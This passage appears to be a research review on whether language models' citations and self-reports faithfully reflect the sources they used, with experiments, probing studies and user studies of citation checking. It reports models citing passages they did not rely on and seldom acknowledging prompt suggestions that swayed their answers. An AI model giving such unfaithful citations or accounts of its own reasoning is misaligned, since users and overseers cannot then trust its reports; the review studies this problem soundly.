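Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking whether a cited passage supports a claim inherently cannot detect that the claim came from training. They argue that a model answering from training picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support the claim. Their argument holds for ordinary post-rationalisation.

But that explanation does not fit the paper's own experiment, which removed the original number from every passage, so no passage supported a number that came from training. When a model answered 1977, the passages it cited contained a different number, and a competent checker should have detected the mismatch. Instead, on Qwen2.5-7B, the checker gave the cited passages a higher average support score for numbers from training (0.33) than for numbers from the passages (0.21).

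The failure is therefore at least partly due to weaknesses in these checkers. All four were small specialised models, and the researchers did not try a large language model, such as the one that graded Google's AI Overviews. A better checker might catch an answer that states a general norm and cites a lease with a different term, but it still couldn't catch a guess that happened to match the lease.

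### When the passages and the training agree

Counterfactual substitution has a related limit, because it shows which source a model follows when the passage and its training conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree. A model might take 1977 from an unaltered passage, yet fall back on its training when the altered passage gives an implausible 1952. The test would then count a faithful citation as unfaithful. Or the model might normally answer from training but defer to a passage that contradicts it, and the test would then miss an unfaithful citation. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that conflict tests conflate where an answer came from with how a model resolves disagreements.

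For 191 of the numbers tested, about 45%, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without the passage but gave the altered number when the passage was changed. With the original passages, each of these numbers could have come from the passage, from training, or from both. The model may therefore cite passages it did not need more often than the published rate of 8.2%.

Removing passages does not solve the problem either. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave three open models extra training on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then built prompts in which half the segments came from those texts and half from texts left out of that training. They adapted four attribution methods to tell the two kinds of segment apart. These methods mostly work by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the effect. The best result was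 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

If a model can give an answer without a passage, removing the passage changes the answer little, whether or not the model used it, so the methods had little effect to measure. A low score could mean that the passage was irrelevant or that it repeated something the model had already learned. Outputs alone may not distinguish these cases, which is one reason for research on the internal mechanism of citing, such as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026).

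### What carries over to private facts

All three main studies used public facts that the models could have learned in training. A model can't recall private details, such as a user's rent, that weren't in its training data, so answers that come from training instead of the cited passage should be less common with a user's own documents. The substitution results support this: Qwen2.5-7B answered from training for 13.2% of the numbers it could produce without passages, but for only 2.9% of those it could not.

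Newer models also rely more heavily on documents when they have no competing knowledge. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models with false passages about news events. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time for events from before its training ended, and 92.0% of the time for later ones. Private facts resemble the later events because the model has little or no knowledge that could contradict the document. It is therefore likely to use a user's files and to repeat any mistakes in them.

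Tests with invented names gave similar results. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, companies, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones, then asked nine models the same questions about both versions. Accuracy was one to five percentage points lower on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 95.7% on the real texts and 92.3% on the invented ones. But when the models made reasoning errors on the invented versions, they gave the real-world answer in only about 1% to 3% of those errors.

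The fall in accuracy suggests that unfamiliar material is slightly harder to reason about, even when facts learned in training do not interfere. In tests that replaced only some of the details, accuracy was lowest when about half were replaced. Many private documents also mix familiar and unfamiliar details. A tenancy file might combine an unknown landlord and rent with a well-known bank, a real city and a standard form of contract.

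Standard terms are the main exception to the argument that a model cannot recall private facts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked language models to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time, and experienced lawyers 59%. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals rather than the particular contract's wording.

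These were commercial contracts, and the test did not involve citations. Even so, it shows that a model can often supply a term of a private document without reading that term. How much a correct answer reveals therefore depends on the kind of fact:

- **An arbitrary fact**, such as a rent of £1,137, is almost impossible to guess. A correct answer is strong evidence that the model used a document, though not necessarily the one it cited.
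- **An unusual term**, such as 60 days' notice where 30 is normal, exposes a guess from training, because the guess would probably be wrong and the lease would contradict it.
- **A typical term**, such as a standard period for returning a deposit, hides the guess. The answer and the citation would both be correct even if the model had ignored the document.

Models also tend to guess when the documents leave something out. In a pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something cut those rates to 0% and 6%.

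Most assistants that answer from documents have an instruction of this kind, so the lower rates are probably the better guide. The models still made a subtler error, making the material sound more definite than it was. For example, they changed "most programmes require 6.5" to say that the required score was 6.5. This happened in 2% and 8% of the covered parts according to one AI grader, and in 17% and 19% according to a stronger one. The study used only 30 cases, all written by one person.

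The copied-word experiments apply differently to personal archives, which contain a lot of repeated wording. A citation that follows matching words doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. Private facts may therefore reduce answers from training without reducing citations to the wrong document.

### Evidence from newer models

Command R+, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and all the models tested except Command R+ were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. No comparable measurement of citations seems to exist for the leading models of 2026. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but this trend may not hold for larger, newer models, because the highest rate came from an 8-billion-parameter model and newer models have been trained differently.

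Tests without citations show that models vary widely in how much they rely on documents versus training. In Lai and Huang's study, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini could answer similar numbers of questions about older events without a passage, but o4-mini adopted 34% of the false answers about those events and GPT-4.1-mini adopted 82%. A model's knowledge alone is evidently not enough to predict which source it will follow.

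Instructions can change these rates just as much. The rates above came from a prompt that allowed the models to use their own knowledge and to settle conflicts with the answer they believed. With a prompt to check the passage but give it priority, o4-mini adopted 87% of the false answers, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. A measured rate may therefore not apply to a product that runs the same model with different instructions.

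Some newer models also discount documents with doubtful claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that when documents made a conflicting claim in an institutional style, Claude Sonnet failed to report roughly one in three as written. When the model reasoned step by step, it often treated such documents as parody or a thought experiment. An assistant that treated an unusual but genuine lease clause this way could report a more common term instead.

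Data on leading models is lacking, but testers could collect it through counterfactual substitution, which needs only the written answers. Abbas and colleagues used open models because their detector needs token probabilities, which makers of closed models do not reveal. A tester could upload a lease to a commercial assistant, ask about the notice period, change 60 days to 55 in every copy and file name, and ask again in a fresh session. Repeating the question with the unaltered lease would show how much the answers vary on their own.

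## What a model's internal states and own reports show about its sources

Counterfactual substitution shows where an answer came from, but it requires changing the documents and asking again. A tenant might prefer to ask the assistant whether it got "60 days" from the lease. The reply is useful only if the model keeps some record of how it produced the answer and uses that record when asked. Researchers have looked for such a record in the numbers a model computes as it works, mostly using short prompts, public facts and open models.

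Following earlier work by Lindsey, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a genuine report about an internal state to be both accurate and grounded. A grounded report depends causally on the state it describes, so changing the state would change the report. A document assistant that always replied "from your files" might be right most of the time, but its replies would not be grounded.

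### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss traced what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, adds a citation. They told the model to cite the document only for information taken from it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

The model answered each question twice. In one run, the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the other, it contained a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. The rest of the prompt was the same in both runs.

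The researchers then used a method called activation patching. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or activations, for every token. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, and checked whether the model became more or less inclined to cite. They measured this inclination as the model's score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus its score for a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The effect of a patch on the distractor run is then:

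effect = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

For example, suppose the inclination is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the distractor. If copying one activation into the distractor run raises the inclination to 0, the effect is 0.5, because the inclination has moved halfway from −4 to +4.

The citation depended on several components. An early layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and later layers linked it to the same name in the question. Copying the activation for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. Components in the middle and late layers then added to the signal. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10–30%.

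Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues, above all on whether the document and the question mention the same name. They reasoned that if a citation depended on having used the document, the activation for the answer should be among the strongest influences on the citation. It contributed, but was not among the strongest. They therefore suggest that citing can happen in parallel with answering, so the model might recall "Kampala" from training and cite the document because the names match.

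The experiment is better evidence for the name-matching cue than for the parallel process. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. The distractors also concerned other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell a relevant document from an irrelevant one. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. A model that relied on names alone would cite it anyway. In the lease folder, names would barely help such a model choose the right source, because the tenant's name is likely to appear in the old lease, the renewal and the landlord's email.

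The researchers could also change how often the model cited. Multiplying the output of the relevant components by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But across the full set of questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations and slightly more unwarranted ones, while weakening them reduced both. This looks more like a change in the model's response bias, or how readily it cites, than an improvement in its memory for sources or its judgment of when to cite.

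### Signals of reading and recall

When researchers measure a passage's influence by removing it, the result depends partly on what the model has already learned. Trinh and colleagues ranked passages by their apparent influence on Llama 3 8B before and after giving the model extra training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the two rankings agreed at only 0.36 to 0.43, depending on the method. The researchers consider this a failure of the methods, but a model may rely less on a passage once it has learned the contents.

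*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* trained a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from the supplied passage or from the model's memory. The researchers built examples with only one possible source. They first tested whether the model could supply a name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

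On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the prompts scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording was enough to predict some of the answers but not most of them.

The examples also differed in whether the answer appeared anywhere in the prompt, and a probe could learn to detect that instead of the source. To check, the researchers put answers the model already knew into passages that mentioned them in an unrelated context. The probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more flexible classifier's score fell to 0.54, close to chance. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to the source and partly to the answer's presence in the prompt.

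This matters for the most common case, where the document and the model's training agree. The probe classified 87% of such answers as read from the passage. These classifications can't be checked because nobody has an independent record of where the answers came from, and a probe that detected only the presence of the answer would give a similar result. The probe's training examples also left out numbers and dates, which people often need from documents such as leases.

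### What determines a model's source report

A probe reads a model's internal state from outside. A source report is the model's own statement of where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines such reports.

Their method depends on the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. For every token, each layer stores a key, which later tokens use to find relevant earlier ones, and a value, which contains the information they take from it. Both are sets of numbers that depend on everything before the token, so the word "France" in a question gets different numbers after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. Researchers can replace the stored numbers without changing any visible word.

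The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the OLMo family and two from Qwen. Each conversation contained a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The researchers instructed the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model whether its source was "context" (the document) or "knowledge".

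| Document | Model's answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers considered three ways in which a model might arrive at its report:

- **Rereading the document.** The model checks the document again when someone asks about the source.
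- **Judging the answer.** The model checks whether its answer agrees with what it learned in training.
- **Reading a trace.** The model uses information that it stored in the cache while it was answering.

To test whether models reread the document when reporting their source, researchers let a model answer "Tokyo" from a document, then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant fact before asking about the source. All four models still reported "context" every time. They could quote the replacement document, so they were able to read it. In the opposite test, a model answered "Paris" from its training, and the researchers then inserted a document stating that Paris is the capital. The report never changed from "knowledge" to "context".

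They next took two conversations in which the model had answered "Paris", one with the Paris document and one with the snow document, and copied the cached numbers for the question and answer from the Paris conversation into the snow conversation. The model now reported "context", although the only document in that conversation was about snow. Copying in the other direction changed "context" to "knowledge".

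The report matched the transplanted cache in every such case on all four models, and transplants between conversations with the same kind of document changed nothing. The models cannot have relied only on judging the answer, because the answer was the same before and after the transplant. With longer documents from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the transplanted cache.

In a third set of tests, on the two smaller models, the researchers steered the report without a transplant. They calculated the average difference between the values stored after a supporting document and those stored after an irrelevant one, then added or subtracted a multiple of it, α:

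new value = old value ± α × (supporting average − irrelevant average)

Steering with α = 3 reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. With α = 1, which matches the natural difference, steering reversed between 0% and 43%, so the strongest results required a change larger than the natural difference. A further test copied only the part of another conversation's keys and values that lay along these directions, at its natural size. This reversed 98% of reports on OLMo and 100% on Qwen.

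Steering the model while it answered also changed which source it used. When the document named Tokyo and the instructions favoured the document, steering towards knowledge switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the fact learned in training. When the instructions favoured knowledge, steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document's answer. So the internal signal behind the model's report is connected to its choice of source.

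### Why a source report can still be wrong

Afendulev and colleagues stress that these results show what drives a source report, not that such reports are generally accurate. They kept only conversations in which the original answer and report were as expected, so the perfect transplant results don't measure how often an ordinary source report is right. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of conversations met this requirement, but the prompts were under 300 tokens and the source question had a single wording.

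It is also unclear whether the trace records that the document contained an answer, that the model used the document, or both. The difference matters if the renewal says 60 days and the model answers "60 days" from training. If the trace records only that the document contained an answer, it would lead the model to report "context", and the tenant would get a false report as well as an unfaithful citation.

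Some of the transplant results are consistent with reports that draw on a record of what was available. On three of the four models, copying only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of reports, while copying only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. The model had stored the question's numbers before it began writing the answer. Van Dort and Heuss likewise found an important signal for citing in the question's activations. But a model may settle on an answer while processing the prompt, so the question's cache could also contain a record of what the model used.

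A commercial assistant might lose the trace altogether if it drops the retrieved passages after answering and later reprocesses the conversation without them. The stored numbers for the question and answer would then be different. The deletion test kept the original numbers, so it does not show what the model would report in that situation.

### Telling supplied words from generated ones

A model in a long conversation also has to keep track of what the user wrote and what it wrote itself. If it confuses them, it could later attribute its own guess about a notice period to the tenant. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this ability in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a word-pair task from research on human reality monitoring.

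One study tested six open models (four versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4) on pairs of related words. In some trials the model received both words and had to repeat the second. In others it received only the first and had to come up with the second. The model then said whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (self-generated), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

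When asked about the source immediately, all six models correctly identified every word they had generated. This test was easy because the blank they had filled in was still in their immediate context. Results for supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 was right 94% of the time when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when it did the steps in separate turns, while the smallest Gemma model fell to 48% in separate turns.

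Many of the source errors on supplied words began with copying mistakes. In the single-reply version, the smallest Gemma model failed to reproduce 63% of the supplied words, but it named the right source for every word it copied correctly. When a model replaces the user's word with its own, "internal" is arguably the right answer. But copying mistakes don't explain all the errors. In separate turns, the same model miscopied only 10% of the words, yet it named the right source for just 54% of those it copied correctly.

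In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before any source questions. It then saw only the first word of a pair and had to identify where the second had come from. The advantage for self-generated words reversed. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of supplied words and 38% of self-generated ones.

The models called 76% of supplied words external, but they also called 62% of self-generated words external, so the 76% does not reflect good memory for supplied words. A judge who ignored the source would call both kinds external equally often, and the models' two rates differed by only about 15 percentage points. Most of the models could barely distinguish supplied words from their own. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a discrimination score (d′) of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A score of 0 means no discrimination, and an unbiased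 judge with a score of 2 would be right about 84% of the time.

In an earlier study with these word pairs, people made the same kind of error, tending to mistake imagined words for perceived ones. Ranjan and colleagues explain the models' results with the theory used for people, in which supplied items carry more detail about their context. But a simple preference for the answer "external" would explain much of the pattern equally well. Unlike people, the models should also have been able to look up the original pairs, which were in the same conversation.

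The researchers left the maximum conversation length at the default of the software that ran the models, which complicates the comparison. If this limit was too short for some conversations, the software would have cut off the earliest pairs, and the models could not have looked them up. Llama 3.3 scored well, so this probably doesn't explain all the failures.

Telling the models after each response whether they had been right did not improve their average accuracy, which stayed at about 57%. The preference for "external" disappeared, as accuracy became 57% for both kinds of word. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 improved on the shorter lists, while the smallest Gemma model began to give the wrong source more often than the right one.

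### Confidence about sources

In the immediate test, the models were more confident when they were right. After the delay, confidence was no longer linked to accuracy, so a user could not tell from a model's confidence whether it had lost track of a source. Within the same conversation, average confidence for right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale.

The choice of model mattered far more. The odds of a higher confidence rating differed by a factor of 40 between the most and least confident models. Feedback slightly worsened the relationship between confidence and correctness, making the models a little more confident when they were wrong.

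With feedback on the shorter lists, Llama 3.3's discrimination score rose to 2.3, but its confidence became a worse-than-chance guide to whether it was right. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became more informative. The overall result was poor because the difference in its confidence between supplied and self-generated words did not match the difference in its accuracy. A single confidence threshold for all answers would therefore have misled a user.

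Confidence can also carry information that a model's stated answer lacks. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the internal computation of eight open models on some trials but not others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The yes-or-no reports were uninformative. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered that nothing had changed on all 190 scored trials. Its confidence still predicted whether that answer was right somewhat better than chance (0.65, where chance is 0.5). Only one other model showed this effect, and the effect was weaker.

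### Asking larger and specially trained models

The newest commercial models do not reliably report what influenced their answers either. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge that a suggestion in the prompt influenced their answer when it did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 55%. But GPT-5.5 also credited the suggestion in 23% of cases where it had made no difference. If the two kinds of case were equally common, GPT-5.5 would be right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

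These figures may not apply directly to document assistants. A model may treat a suggestion as pressure to resist, and it has less reason to play down its use of a file the user asked it to read. But a user's own documents can contain suggestions too. If the landlord's email had nudged an assistant towards answering 45 days, a denial from a model that omits 90% of such influences would be almost worthless as evidence.

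Training can improve self-reports. The same study trained three small open models to recognise which information had changed their answers. They then scored 0.69 to 0.77 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while no leading model scored above 0.62. The training had not included TruthfulQA questions. A larger or more capable model therefore isn't necessarily better at reporting what influenced its answer.

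*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, describes another case in which training helped. Researchers taught models to weigh the features of a choice in particular ways, then asked them how heavily they had weighed each one. The correlation between reported and actual weights was about 0.5 for both models tested and rose to about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. These weights were stable preferences that applied across many choices, so the experiment did not test whether models can accurately report what happened in a single answer, which is what a citation concerns.

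Researchers may also be able to check a self-report by looking inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compared the components that models used to make a decision with those they used to describe their preferences. The overlap was greater in models whose descriptions were accurate. Comparing the components a model uses to answer with those it uses to cite would address the main gap in the citation experiment on Llama, though the method has so far worked only in a restricted setting.

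### Long answers from many documents

The controlled tasks show that a model's internal state contains information related to its sources, but not that its citations or self-reports reliably reflect this information when it writes a long answer from many documents. The few results from such answers are discouraging.

Van Dort and Heuss applied their adjustment to 6,808 questions that required several documents. Before the adjustment, Llama cited exactly the necessary documents in 0.1% of cases. Strengthening the citing components raised this to 2.4%. The true rates are probably higher, because the scoring missed phrases such as "from Document 1". Even so, a mechanism that helps a model decide whether to cite a single document seems to help little in choosing among several.

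Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, looked for internal signs of wrong citations in reports that two small Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. At each citation, they measured how much the model's attention components drew on the documents and how strongly its feed-forward layers, which store much of its learned knowledge, contributed. A larger model had judged whether each cited document supported the text, so the study tested for citation correctness rather than faithfulness.

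The best detector scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it caught about 69% of the wrong citations, but two-thirds of its warnings were false. A standard self-assessment method, which uses the model's own estimate of whether its output is true, scored 0.48, no better than chance. A true statement can still have the wrong citation, which may explain part of this failure.

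Correct citations came with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers, contrary to the common view that errors arise when a model relies too much on its training. Dassen and colleagues suggest that learned knowledge helps confirm what the model reads. If so, private facts could be harder to cite correctly, because the model has no prior knowledge of them. But this remains a guess, because feed-forward layers do more than recall facts and the experiment used only news documents.

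Private facts should make it easier to tell whether a model read an answer or recalled it, but not which of several similar documents the answer came from. In the cache experiments, each prompt contained one document, and the source reports had only two possible values, "context" and "knowledge". An assistant that took "30 days" from the old lease but cited the renewal could truthfully report "context" and still give the tenant the wrong notice period.

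## User studies of checking citations

The tenant could catch a wrong "30 days" by opening the cited renewal, but user studies suggest that most people would not open it and that some who did would still accept the wrong figure. The studies used web searches, quiz questions and science articles, so they are only indirect evidence of how people treat citations to their own files.

### How often people open a source

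Researchers have measured citation checking both in ordinary browsing and in experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded a month of browsing by 900 US adults. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people hard two-option quiz questions, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems.

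| Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | 1% of visits |
| People's own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| ChatGPT, the most-checked of nine systems (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Quiz questions (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
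| Questions put to ChatGPT while thinking aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 63.8% |

The highest rate comes from 16 people who explained their reasoning as they worked, which probably made them more careful than usual. The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links and saved the result pages in April, though the searches took place in March. Many of the searchers also had little reason to check anything.

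Averages don't show how widely people differ. In the quiz experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one at all four opportunities.

Participants also checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, they clicked a source 28.2% of the time if the answer was right and 27.9% if it was wrong. At that rate, nearly three-quarters of wrong answers go unchecked, even if the source would make the error obvious.

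### How citations affect trust

Ding and colleagues randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some saw links that a web search had found for the answer, and others saw links taken from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be reliable.

After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Both effects are small, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The researchers also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

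The gap in trust between answers with relevant citations and those with random ones is weak evidence that people noticed the irrelevant links. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw a link's address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for about one answer in ten, so each check would have had to lower trust by nearly three points to produce the average gap of 0.27. But answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55 for trust. Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

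Kim and colleagues measured whether people adopted an answer and how they rated it. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the answer was right, sources raised agreement from 67.2% to 73.4%. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but also made them more confident after a wrong answer (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 without sources).

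When shown a wrong answer, participants who clicked a source still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. The 13-point gap may overstate the benefit of clicking, because participants chose whether to click. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment did not test what happens when an assistant cites the wrong document.

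*Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's preferences between answers from competing search assistants. People favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with their choices (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so people may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison for questions about scientific literature, users did prefer relevant and correctly attributed citations. Those users may have known the sources better or read more carefully.

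Some people also take a citation as evidence of how the assistant reached its answer. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". The participant was assuming citation faithfulness, which users cannot confirm by opening the document.

### Full text, passages or an explanation

The form of the evidence affects which errors people catch when they check an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for checking. The 162 US adults, recruited online, each saw 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on conservation research. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article described a study in Scotland, but the wrong answer placed it in Alberta, Canada.

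Each participant had one kind of aid throughout, with 54 people in each group:

- **The full article**, as a PDF that they could search.
- **Three passages** from the article, chosen by a keyword search for the paragraphs closest to the answer.
- **An explanation** by a language model that had read the article.

Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect and rated their confidence. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the aid, so the results show how well people check when they do check.

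The published averages also allow an estimate of how many wrong answers each group caught. Let *c* be the share of correct answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers that they rejected. With 30% of answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7*c* + 0.3*w*

acceptance = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives *w* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. The two rows marked "estimated" come from this calculation.

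| Result | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

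People shown passages took over a quarter less time than people shown the full article, with no reliable loss of accuracy. People shown explanations were faster still, and their overall accuracy did not differ reliably either, but they missed about 60% of the wrong answers and were just as confident as everyone else. They were much worse at catching errors than people shown the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or passages (by 1.78).

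Overall accuracy hides this problem because it also counts the correct answers people accept. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 92% with explanations, 89% with the full article and 84% with passages. People given explanations would have had the highest accuracy while still accepting most of the wrong answers. For a tenant about to give notice, the share of errors caught is more useful than overall accuracy.

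People who used the passages also rejected more correct answers, an estimated 16% against 9% for those who used the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm them. Consistent with this, the group was most cautious about lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. For short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three aids. For lists and summaries, accuracy was reliably higher with the full article than with explanations (by 0.57 standard deviations) and perhaps higher than with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

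The researchers in this experiment told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, so its explanations were slanted, and it only sometimes objected to a wrong answer. The result gives reason for caution about asking an assistant to defend its own answer. A model that argued both for and against an answer might do less harm, and Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which such explanations showed promise.

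The experiment also used only passages from the right article, whereas a search of a personal archive may return passages from the wrong document. In the lease folder, a search for text resembling "30 days' notice" would probably return the old lease, and the tenant would see a genuine quotation that matched the answer. To catch the error, the tenant would have to notice which lease the quotation came from, and the experiment did not test that skill.

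### Display remedies

Quoted passages are the best supported of the common proposals for displaying sources. The comparison by Irons and colleagues supports showing the relevant text itself rather than a model's account of it, and keeping the full document available for complicated answers. They tested each aid separately, so the benefit of combining them is still a conjecture.

Some systems also highlight the matching words. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, which retrieves three supporting paragraphs, bolds the words they share with the answer, and shows how closely the answer matches the source. The paper reports no measurement of how this affects the number of errors users catch. Highlighting would help a reader find a number in a long clause. It might also make a wrong document more convincing, since "60 days" would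 be bold in an email about a gym membership as well as in the renewal. Showing the document's title, date and parties beside the quotation would address that problem more directly, but this also needs testing.

Another proposal is to mark which words come from the documents and which the model added. These marks would target blending, but user tests of them are hard to find. They would also depend on automatically detecting where the words came from, which is still unreliable. Wrong marks could be worse than none if users assumed that unmarked text was safe.

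A warning phrase might prompt people to check citations. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had six people answer quiz questions with a chatbot that sometimes began its answers with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the phrase appeared and 30% when it did not. After opening a source, they adopted 57.8% of answers with a matching citation and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one.

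This study had only six participants, so it is a pilot at most, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people adopted nearly every unchecked answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of unchecked answers with a matching citation, even though nobody could tell the two apart without opening the source. The phrase would also need to appear mainly on doubtful answers, because users might learn to ignore it if it appeared on every answer.

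Kim and colleagues also suggest placing sources above the explanation and highlighting contradictions within an answer. They tested neither display, but they found that people agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, against 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. Highlighting contradictions would not help when an answer is consistent but cites the wrong lease.

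### Whether owners catch more errors

No study appears to have tested whether people catch more citation errors in their own documents than in other people's, and there are plausible arguments in both directions. The main experiments deliberately used unfamiliar material. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, and Irons and colleagues picked articles with details that participants were unlikely to know.

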